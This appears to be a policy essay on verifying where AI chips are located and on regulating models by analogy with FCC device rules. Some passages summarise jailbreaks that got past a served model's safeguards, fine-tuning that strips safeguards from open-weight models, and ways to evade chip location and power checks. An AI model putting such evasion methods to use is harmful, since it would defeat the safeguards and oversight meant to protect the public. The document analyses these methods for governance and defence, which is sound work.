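In October federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company, whom they accuse of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). On 8 December prosecutors unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive diverted Nvidia servers to China on behalf of a company called Megaspeed (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026)).

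C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade through public records, had already investigated Megaspeed. Press reports call the company the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS found a network of owners who may have ties to China. This ownership is a reason for suspicion, but it does not by itself show that any chip moved.

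C4ADS's other two findings concern actual chips, in much smaller numbers. Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Trade data from 2023 to 2025 showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on the way to Hong Kong and mainland China. Together, the purchases and shipments were worth less than 1 per cent of the value in the March case. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the records, so it would have missed any that careful smugglers left out.

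Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips are therefore mostly statistical. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) drew on reports by six news outlets that suggested tens to hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled in 2024. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites a later estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined. Jacob Feldgoise, the researcher she interviewed, warns that nobody knows how much smuggling stays hidden. The true total would be twice the known amount if investigators have found half of the smuggled chips, and ten times that amount if they have found a tenth.

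US officials learn of diversion from trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies that report themselves, and checks on buyers abroad. They have also secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can expose a whole smuggling route, but officials have to suspect the shipment first, and a smuggler who finds the device can throw it away.

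BIS has few people to inspect chips abroad. In the mid-2020s it had only about a dozen export control officers stationed overseas, who checked every kind of controlled product, and for a time a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The number may have risen since, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, still describes a small budget and outdated technology as of July 2026. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar thinks would not be enough. At eight chips to a server, 450,000 chips would fill more than 56,000 servers, too many for a dozen officers to inspect even if they knew where the servers were.

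### Timing a chip's reply

Officials can check a chip's location without visiting it by using ping-based location verification. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number to sign, as in remote attestation, and records how long the reply takes.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). The message has to go there and back, so:

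distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres away.

Suppose a company says that its chip is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, and light takes slightly more than 17 milliseconds to get there and back. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from the chip in under 17 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen. Ruling out all of China requires a limit of about 13 milliseconds, because the southern tip of Hainan is only about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A chip that really is in Singapore should reply within a few milliseconds, well under either limit.

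Internet signals travel more slowly than light in a vacuum. Light travels through ordinary glass fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a reply from Shenzhen by cable would take at least 26 milliseconds, and usually longer because cables do not run straight. A regulator could use fewer landmark servers by basing the limit on normal internet speeds. But IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) warns that a smuggler could use dark fibre, a private cable with no other traffic on it, to get a faster reply than the regulator expected. A limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum would hold for any cable.

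#### Why a chip can look farther away but not nearer

The owner of a chip can make it look up to 3,000 kilometres farther away by using software that holds each reply for 20 milliseconds. The owner cannot make it look closer than it is, because the signal would have to travel faster than light.

Putting a small computer in Singapore to relay the landmark server's request would not help a smuggler hide a chip in Shenzhen. The computer would still have to send the request to the chip and wait for the signed reply, which would add to the response time.

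A quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is close to the server that timed it, while a slow one may mean a busy network, an indirect cable route or a chip in China. The system should therefore test whether a chip is near the place where its owner says it is. If a chip declared in Singapore were smuggled to Shenzhen, it would stop passing its test, but the system would not show where it had gone.

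Chips that are where they should be will sometimes fail too. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, an online post that works through the arithmetic, points out that network congestion would cause false alarms. Repeating the test removes most of them, since a chip needs only one quick reply to pass. If one reply in ten were too slow by chance, six failures in a row would happen about once in a million. But congestion can last for hours, so the tests would have to be spread over several days.

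Estimating a chip's location from how quickly it replies to a server works least well near borders. Seoul is less than 400 kilometres from the nearest part of mainland China, so a landmark server there would need an answer within about 2.5 milliseconds to rule out a chip being in mainland China. Each millisecond the chip takes to sign its reply adds 150 kilometres to its estimated maximum distance from the server. The regulator would therefore need landmark servers close to the data centres, and chips that sign quickly.

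IAPS estimates that such methods are precise to within 10 to 1,000 kilometres, compared with a few metres for satellite positioning such as GPS. But GPS signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and IAPS says that anyone can fake them with about $200 of equipment.

#### If someone steals the key

Because no signal travels faster than light, a fast reply shows that the device holding the private key is nearby, but that device may not be the chip. A smuggler who could copy the key out of a chip could put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would answer every test in a millisecond while the chip worked in Shenzhen. The TEE.fail attack took this kind of key from a server's main processor, but not from the AI chip itself.

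In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware, which would be harder for a thief to copy than an identifying number. Their method identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Many more chips would resemble one another among the millions in use, and a chip's fingerprint might change as it aged.

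### The CSET study

In September 2026, *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared seven methods by whether their results were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The methods were physical, video and mail-in inspections, inventory software, GPS, inferring a chip's location from the networks around it, and timed replies. Feldgoise, a co-author, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed replies currently meet all four criteria. The others fall short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

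The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to see whether physical inspections or timed replies would find more diverted chips for the money. Physical inspections did not beat timed replies in any of them. The result is fairly robust because it did not depend on one guess about prices or smuggling rates, though every scenario used the same underlying model. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up leads from the timed replies.

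CSET expects that BIS would use failed tests to decide where to look, and that smugglers would have to spend money to get round the system. Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

CSET also thinks that the debate has paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings:

- Some chips under export control lack the secure enclave (a protected area that holds the signing key) that the method relies on.
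- A chip that loses its internet connection cannot answer, whatever the reason.
- Signing in software is cheap but the least secure option. Signing in new hardware is the most secure, but it does nothing about chips already sold. CSET recommends a compromise, signing in firmware.

Avellar adds that timed replies reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. Much smuggling happens at that stage, before the chips have ever been switched on. A regulator would need to set a deadline for each chip's first reply. A firmware update would reach smuggled chips only if their users chose to install it.

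#### Who should run it

CSET recommends letting each company use its own method during a trial period, after which BIS could require the best one or leave the choice open. But CSET wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, so that nobody with an interest in the result runs the test.

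*Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nvidia now requires foreign companies that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which estimates location from server data and communication delays. Nvidia provides the software free and is setting up a team for national security and global intelligence, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). These are real steps, but Nvidia would be checking its own customers. The FCC has a similar worry about certification bodies that share an owner with the laboratory whose work they review.

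#### What it would cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system for verifying chip location would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) attributes a different estimate to IAPS: 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is more than the 2024 estimate for several years of operation.

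CSET's range for the number of landmark servers starts lower, at 39. At $25,000 each, these would cost $975,000 a year, so the IAPS total would fund the smallest network for about a year. That total seems more plausible for a scheme limited to a few high-risk countries than for a global one.

Even the highest figure is less than 3 per cent of the budget the administration requested for BIS, and about what 400 smuggled chips would cost at the prices C4ADS found. It covers the servers but not the engineering work at the chipmakers or the staff to investigate each alarm. Both would cost more than the servers, and the staff would probably cost the most.

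### The critics

*The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that timed replies would be a security risk because they would give hackers two new targets. One is the secure enclave, which exists to keep customers' data private and would now have to communicate with outsiders. The other is the network of landmark servers, which attackers could flood with traffic or feed false delays.

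Any new function in a secure enclave may contain mistakes, so location checks should be tested before they are required. The risk is smaller than it may seem, though, because the chip does not need its own internet connection. The owner's server can pass on the landmark server's question and the chip's signed answer. An attack on the landmark servers would stop the checks, but the chips would keep working, provided that nobody connects the system to a kill switch.

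The Information Technology Industry Council objects that a government mandate would make foreign customers doubt the privacy of American technology and look elsewhere (DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*). Supporters such as the CAIS Action Fund answer that the Act would leave location data with companies, which would notify the authorities only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Foreign buyers may not find that reassuring, because most of those companies would be American.

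The hardest objection to answer is that knowing where a chip is reveals little about how it is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company, or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass a timed test in both cases. Location checks are still useful, because most of the prosecutions concern chips that did cross a border. But since November 2026 the export rules have also covered remote access, and a timed test cannot show who is renting a chip.

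### Inspections, registries and customer records

An inspector can learn much more on site, and does not have to count every chip. If a company has secretly sold one chip in ten and the inspector asks to see 30 chips, picked at random by serial number, the chance that all 30 are there is about 4 per cent (0.9^30). If the company has sold only one in a hundred, the inspector would need to sample about 300 chips to have a similar chance of catching it. Inspections can still be large. One of the US cases that EconoTimes summarises involved inspecting 2,107 servers.

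Inspecting a sample of chips works only if the company cannot prepare for the inspection and the chips are genuine. The March case involved fake equipment, so checking the serial number on a label is not enough. The inspector should make each sampled chip sign a random number on the spot, which a dummy could not do.

Video inspections are cheaper, but Avellar notes that a company could stage them or generate the footage with AI. Avellar also suggests that BIS start accrediting private auditors. The FCC had trouble with foreign laboratories it could not question, which suggests that BIS should accredit only auditors it can compel to answer questions.

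#### A registry of chips

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, its buyer and the place where it is meant to be. IAPS compares it to the registers that mobile networks use to block stolen phones, which identify each handset by a unique number.

CNAS (2025) proposes that BIS use its existing powers to require a notice whenever anyone exports a controlled chip, re-exports it or transfers it to a new owner. These notices would form a registry of where each chip should be, and timed replies or inspections would show whether it was there. Without the registry, a chip could pass through three resellers, and it would be unclear who was responsible if it failed to reply. But the registry would contain only what people report, and a shell company can file a correct notice that doesn't reveal who controls the company.

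#### What sellers and cloud companies know

Sellers can look for shell companies before they ship anything. Avellar recommends automated searches of company filings for hidden links to blacklisted organisations, and a comparison of the buyer's stated purpose with its known business. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The second check would have been useful there, because a drug company may want some AI chips but few need that many.

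These checks happen once, before the sale. A cloud company that rents out chips deals with each customer continuously and records the customer's name, payment method, number of chips and hours of use. The chip counts and hours give a good idea of how much computing a customer has done. DeepSeek reported that the main training run for its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly two months on 2,048 chips. A cloud company that billed one customer for that much use would know that the customer had run a large computation.

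A cloud company might not know what its customers use its chips for. A customer can spread the work over several accounts or providers, and a shell company can rent chips as easily as it can buy them. The cloud company could look more closely at the traffic between chips and how steadily they work, since training tends to keep thousands of chips busy day and night, while demand from a chatbot's users varies with the time of day. Looking at the customer's data would destroy the confidentiality that customers pay for.

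### Finding data centres from outside

A government that has no access to a site can still estimate its electricity use from satellite images. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the rest of the server and the cooling roughly doubles that. A cluster of 100,000 would need about 140 megawatts, the average use of more than 100,000 American homes. A load that large requires large power lines, substations and rows of cooling equipment, all visible from above. The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images and planning documents to estimate the capacity of major data centres.

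Smaller sites are harder to spot from above. The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 would need about 3 megawatts, comparable to a large hospital, and could sit unnoticed in an ordinary office block or an existing data centre. Overhead images also cannot distinguish a smuggled Nvidia chip from a legal one or a Chinese-made one. Even if all 450,000 smuggled chips are now running in China, together they use perhaps 630 megawatts, spread over many buildings that contain other machines.

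A building's electricity records can suggest that it is being used to train AI, but a cryptocurrency mine also draws steady power all day. If a country does not cooperate, foreign officials would have to estimate the building's power use over time from a distance.

### Which questions can be answered today?

| Method | Place | Owner or user | Scale | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | Roughly, if the chip answers | No | Only chips that answer | No |
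| Inspections | Yes, on the day | Whoever runs the site | Yes | Only with access to records or code |
| Chip registry | As reported | As reported | As reported | No |
| Cloud records | The provider's sites | The named customer | Yes, for that provider | Some clues |
| Power and satellite images | Yes, for large sites | Sometimes | Roughly, for large sites | Very few clues |

Regulators can already get a good idea of where a chip is if its owner is willing and the chip can sign a reply. But smuggled chips are the least likely to reply, and for those a regulator can at best learn that a chip has gone missing.

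The scale of chip use is fairly easy to establish in very large data centres, and for customers of a cloud company that hands over its records. New hardware could help with smaller data centres. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could confirm which other chips they are connected to. No regulator has required such chips.

Ownership is harder to check because the buyer named on a contract may be a shell company. Investigators can expose this using records from banks, company registers and customs, as C4ADS's work on Megaspeed suggests, but the process is slow and often begins after the chips have gone.

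Hardware checks in use today reveal almost nothing about a chip's workload. The most direct way to find out is to ask the developer. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists interviews, audits of documents and training transcripts, and code reviews, which need the developer's cooperation or a legal power to compel it. However, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) argues that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres without speculative technology, though some agreements would first need major investment in new equipment.

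If a foreign data centre abused the exemption for recommendation systems, its chips would still pass every timed test under today's checks, and an inspector would find each one in its rack. BIS would probably learn of the abuse only from an insider.

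## Do rules for devices work for AI models?

Checks on chips reveal very little about the work the chips are doing, so a government concerned about that work might try to approve the AI model instead. The FCC's methods suit models even less than they suit chips. A trained model is a file of parameters, usually called weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Sending 70 GB of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about nine minutes and costs almost nothing.

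A smuggler who wants another H100 has to buy or steal one, and a radio that interferes with an airport's radar is in a particular place. An AI model, however, can be copied and run in thousands of places at once. Seizing one copy does not take the model away from anyone else, and a registry like the one CNAS proposes for chips would have no fixed number of copies to count.

### What would a laboratory measure?

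A laboratory can approve a router because the rules reduce to a few numerical limits, such as one watt of power at the antenna. AI models have no equivalent set of limits. Their output depends on what users ask, and nobody can test every possible request. Many of their abilities also have both good and bad uses. For example, a model that finds security holes in software helps programmers repair them and criminals exploit them.

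Developers therefore train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add separate systems that block them. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of asking that get round these safeguards. Anthropic released its Claude model Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), its staff, American and British government testers and outside organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. Within three days of the release, the US government had learned of a method that got past them in some cases. Anthropic considers that method minor, but suspects that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak.

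The industry has no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, so governments have no agreed standard for when to act, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) points out. The company is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
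- how much effort it takes to turn the result into a real attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain the technique

These questions are sensible, but an expert has to judge each one, and some of the answers would change after the test. For example, a jailbreak would look less serious as other models improved, and more serious once somebody posted the technique online. By contrast, a router that stays within its power limit will continue to do so if nobody alters it. Approving a model would resemble the FCC's slow guidance process for immature technologies.

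### Weights that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the fact that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. They cannot recall the file or install a fix on other people's computers. Further training, known as fine-tuning, can weaken the model's safeguards, sometimes unintentionally.

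Researchers often test safety only on the model as its developer released it, which may make the safeguards look stronger than they are, according to *TamperBench* (2026), a system for testing how well models withstand tampering. The FCC faced a similar problem with radio scanners, and from 1992 the law made approval depend on what an owner could readily turn a scanner into. OpenAI ran a comparable test in August 2025, when it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. Its researchers trained a version to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still performed worse than o3, a model OpenAI was already selling. A developer can therefore test for harmful modifications before release. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and people who download the weights may later have better techniques than those available in 2025.

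Other researchers have tried to make the weights themselves resist retraining. In a method presented at a 2025 conference, Tamirisa and colleagues simulated attempts to remove the safeguards while training the model, and reported that the safeguards lasted through hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. A group that included Princeton researchers re-examined this defence and a similar one, and found that small changes in how the test was run could make a safeguard fail after it had looked durable. Similarly, in 2009 some Wi-Fi radios detected the FCC's fixed test signal every time but missed real radar. *TamperBench* partly addresses this weakness in testing by running many kinds of attack within one framework, so the inventors of a defence do not choose the only test it faces. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) continues the work on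 simulated attacks at a larger scale.

A different approach, filtering the training data, has produced the most encouraging result so far. In August 2025, researchers at the non-profit group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed text related to biological threats before training their models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

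The likely reason is that a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, just as the "10-metre" radios still had their forbidden channels switched off, whereas a filtered model never acquired it. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied or a search tool found. They were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering seems better suited to narrow subjects than to hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skills that developers would not want to remove.

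### Models served over the internet

Many companies never publish the weights of their best models. They keep the weights on servers they own or rent, and customers send requests over the internet. The companies can therefore watch for misuse, change the safeguards for everyone at once and refuse service.

This is the closest thing in AI to a Wi-Fi access point that must consult a database before it transmits, though the access point checks once a day and the developer can check every request. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous cybersecurity work during each conversation and can block the reply. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. After the June discovery, it trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Nobody had to install anything, whereas an update for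 a rooftop radio has no effect until the owner accepts it. However, the new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming.

A customer cannot disable a check that runs on somebody else's computer, but this protection has gaps. A thief who copied the weights would have the equivalent of an open-weight model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a served model through a controlled service, and *TamperBench* cites research showing that harmful changes can get past the developer's screening. The developer also oversees its own product, whereas an independent company runs the Wi-Fi database with the FCC's approval.

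A database can enforce a rule only if it holds the facts the rule depends on. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The 6 GHz Wi-Fi rules avoid this problem because they depend on position and power, and each access point reports its position. By analogy, a rule for served models should depend on something the developer can check.

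The models stayed off for more than two weeks, which seems to have influenced buyers. An article in Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, argues that American AI companies lost trust that they will find hard to regain. It reports that Sakana, a Japanese AI company, advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that the US defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models. Both companies had something to sell, so their statements are weak evidence of what customers did. Still, if governments abruptly withdraw served models, some buyers will prefer models that nobody can withdraw.

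A customer can also use an open-weight model through a hosting company that runs it on its own servers. The host can monitor and refuse requests much as a developer would. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but argues that companies providing access to models are often the best placed to deal with misuse. That is a good argument for placing duties on hosts, though a user with enough chips can avoid hosts by running the model privately.

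### Who answers for a modified model in Europe?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks. The provider is normally the company that developed the model and put it on the market. Its duties include documenting how it trained the model. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

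Someone who changes another company's model can become a provider too if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Regulators judge this case by case, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. As a guide, the European Commission (2025) will generally presume a significant change if the modifier uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

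Modifiers often don't know how much computation the original developer used. When they don't, the guidelines instead use a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

The threshold for becoming a provider is high. Computation for a given model grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so someone modifying a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach the threshold after training it on about 5 trillion more. The heaviest attack in the data-filtering study used 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning the 15-trillion-token model on that much text would take about 0.002 per cent of the original computation, and the modifier would have to do nearly 17,000 times as much to reach the threshold. The Commission expected few modifications to qualify in 2025, but more may do so as developers spend a larger share of their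 computation on later stages of training.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a modifier who crosses the threshold only has to document the modification. The original provider faces no such threshold, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), because its later training always counts as part of the same model's life. It can therefore repair a model without creating a new one, and its duties continue. The FCC had to use waivers to get a similar result for routers on the Covered List.

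| | FCC rule for a modified radio | EU guide for a modified model |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers new duties | A change without the grant holder's authority | A significant change, presumed above a third of the original computation |
| What the modifier takes on | Responsibility for the device's compliance | A provider's duties, limited to the modification |
| Effect of a small but harmful change | The modifier is responsible | Usually none |

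The FCC's rule on responsible parties has no minimum size, so it applies even to a change that took a minute. The EU's threshold measures how much effort went into a change, which is a poor guide to how much the change matters. A modest amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, while a much larger amount might only teach it another language.

The Commission had good reasons to set a high threshold, however. Many companies fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, such as answering customers' questions, and a provider's duties would burden all of them. Citizens band (CB) radio showed the problems that can arise when a rule covers more people than a regulator can supervise. A lower threshold would also do little to stop malicious modifiers, who are unlikely to file documents.

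### Review before release in the United States

No US statute requires developers to get an AI model approved. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026) set up a voluntary process instead. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which AI systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order states that nothing in the section on this process authorises mandatory licensing.

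*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) warns that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the dangers. The order also does not define "covered frontier model".

The White House completed its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A router maker can look up the FCC's limits before it pays for a test, but Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* asks whether any developer, customer or member of Congress could say what makes a model subject to the framework. It suggests keeping the detailed tests classified and publishing a general threshold based on computing power or capability. This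 is a good compromise. A secret test is harder to prepare for, but companies still need to know whether they have to take it.

#### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. He made this case in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and returned to the subject in Lawfare on 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), he says the secrecy leaves it unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

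The argument rests on events soon after the order. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Conner accepts that no single step creates a licensing system, but thinks that together they let the president decide what standards a model must meet and when the public may have it. Some people on the right had already reached the same view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on 26 June, calls the order a de facto preapproval regime.

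Anthropic's account of its own case supports part of this. The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later tested the technique and found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. The company had an interest in minimising the problem, but its tests are specific enough for others to repeat. It says government researchers agreed its safeguards were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as Sobhan (2026) also reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, and users had access again the next day.

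"Licensing" fairly describes how the government treated these two companies, since each needed the government's agreement before the public could use a new model. It describes the whole system less well, because a developer that receives no letter can release what it likes. The FCC's system also has a statute, published limits and a record of each decision, all of which this one lacks. Anthropic says it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, under a process with clear rules. Conner likewise wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with disclosure and judicial review.

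The legal basis is weaker than the FCC's. The legal publication Just Security argues that the president could not impose mandatory licensing without a statute, and that the order does not cite one. The June directive relied on export law instead. It treated a foreigner's use of a model on a company's servers as an export, although the Commerce Department had long advised that supplying computing power over a network was not an export.

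Published weights raise a further problem because a court might treat them as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether they count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

The framework may exempt open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said that it does. Open models were then less capable than the best American ones, which is a reasonable ground for not reviewing them yet. But the exemption would be odd as a permanent rule, because a developer can correct a model it serves after release, as Anthropic did, while the only good opportunity to stop a dangerous open-weight model is before anyone has downloaded it.

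Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for including these models in the government's review. It also quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. The objection is strong against a ban imposed after publication and against any rule aimed at developers in China, who don't need American permission to publish, but it doesn't apply to a review that an American developer must complete before publishing.

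## Where do spectrum and compute differ?

An AI model's weights are easy to copy, but making another advanced chip takes a factory that few companies can build. Rules about devices therefore suit chips better than weights. How well the FCC's methods would work on chips depends on how misusing computing power differs from misusing spectrum.

| | Radio spectrum | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider observe a violation? | Yes, because the signal is the violation | Seldom, and not what the work is for |
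| Where does the harm fall? | Usually near the transmitter | Anywhere |
| Do limits on each device cap the total harm? | Partly | No |
| Does switching off end the harm? | Yes | Partly, because a trained model survives |
| Who are the offenders? | Many, mostly small | Fewer, some with a great deal of money |
| Can the law reach them? | Usually | Often not, once the chips are abroad |
| Who makes the devices? | A great many companies | A handful |

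Most of these differences make chips harder to police than radios, but the concentration of chipmaking and the size of the biggest data centres make them easier to police.

### What an outsider can measure

A sensitive radar can pick up a misused radio from tens of kilometres away. Working chips draw power and give off heat, but these don't show what a calculation is for.

Power draw reveals more than regulators have generally assumed. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. Their method distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from the other jobs with 97 per cent accuracy, including on previously unseen models.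 Training seems to be identifiable mostly by the step in which the chip updates the model's parameters.

A method that is 97 per cent accurate can still produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose an agency metered 100,000 chips, 1,000 of which were secretly training a model, and the method misclassified 3 per cent of the training chips and 3 per cent of the others. It would correctly flag 970 chips and wrongly flag 2,970, so only about a quarter of the alarms would be genuine. Looking at groups of chips would help, since a large training run keeps thousands of them working in step.

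*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines how to detect training from the power draw of a whole building, where one main workload runs on top of many smaller ones. It uses a mathematical model of the power draw rather than readings from a real site, and it estimates how much an operator would lose by hiding a training run. That loss may be small, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that many methods of this kind look easy to fool, for example by running the training 20 per cent slower so that it resembles inference.

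The same paper describes a more robust method for operators who cooperate. An inspector reads the code to confirm that the chips are doing approved work and records their power draw while they do it. Later the inspector only has to check that the draw still matches. The recorded draw serves as a reference point, like a radio's certified configuration.

All these methods need a meter on or near the equipment, and a smuggler will not let anyone install one. They also identify the type of work but not its purpose. A hospital training a model on medical scans and a group training one to design pathogens could produce very similar traces.

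### Harm that travels, adds up and lasts

Radio signals weaken with distance, so the FCC could treat interference in San Juan as a local problem. Shortwave signals are an exception because the upper atmosphere can reflect them across oceans. Distance doesn't limit the harm from an AI model in this way, since someone can train a model in one country and use it to attack a hospital's computers in another.

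Limits on individual radios do not fully cap total interference either. Dale Hatfield, a senior fellow at the Silicon Flatirons Center in Colorado, worries about "RF pollution", meaning unwanted radio energy from many sources. In Technology Policy Institute's *Growing Threats to Wireless Communications Spectrum Series* (2024), he singles out switch-mode power supplies, the compact converters found in many phone and laptop chargers. In Silicon Flatirons' *Spectrum Enforcement Conference Report* (2016), he worried that policymakers underrated enforcement just as the number of devices was about to grow explosively.

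Geography still limits the total radio power a receiver picks up. If identical devices were spread evenly over flat, open ground, the power received from each would fall with the square of its distance, but there would be four times as many devices between two and four kilometres away as between one and two. The two groups would therefore contribute equally. In a real town, buildings and hills weaken the distant signals further, so the nearest few devices matter most.

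Computing power adds up much more completely than radio interference, because owners connect chips for that purpose. Seven chips that each fall below an export threshold can together match one that is far above it. Computation also accumulates over time. A radio that transmits legally for a year causes no more interference on the last day than on the first, but 1,000 chips running for 100 days do as much arithmetic as 10,000 running for ten. This suggests that a limit on each chip's speed will often delay a model rather than prevent it.

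Switching off a radio ends its interference at once, even if the fine comes years later. Switching off a cluster of chips stops current work and prevents later work on it, but does not delete a model that the owner has already trained and copied. For example, an inspector who shut down DeepSeek's cluster after it had finished training V3 could not have removed copies of the model stored elsewhere.

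### Who breaks the rules, and where they are

Most of the people the FCC has fined in weather radar cases ran small companies that had little to gain from breaking the rules and could fix the problem in minutes by changing a setting. Radio regulators do face some dangerous opponents, though, and Hatfield says that deliberate jamming and the faking of signals keep him awake at night.

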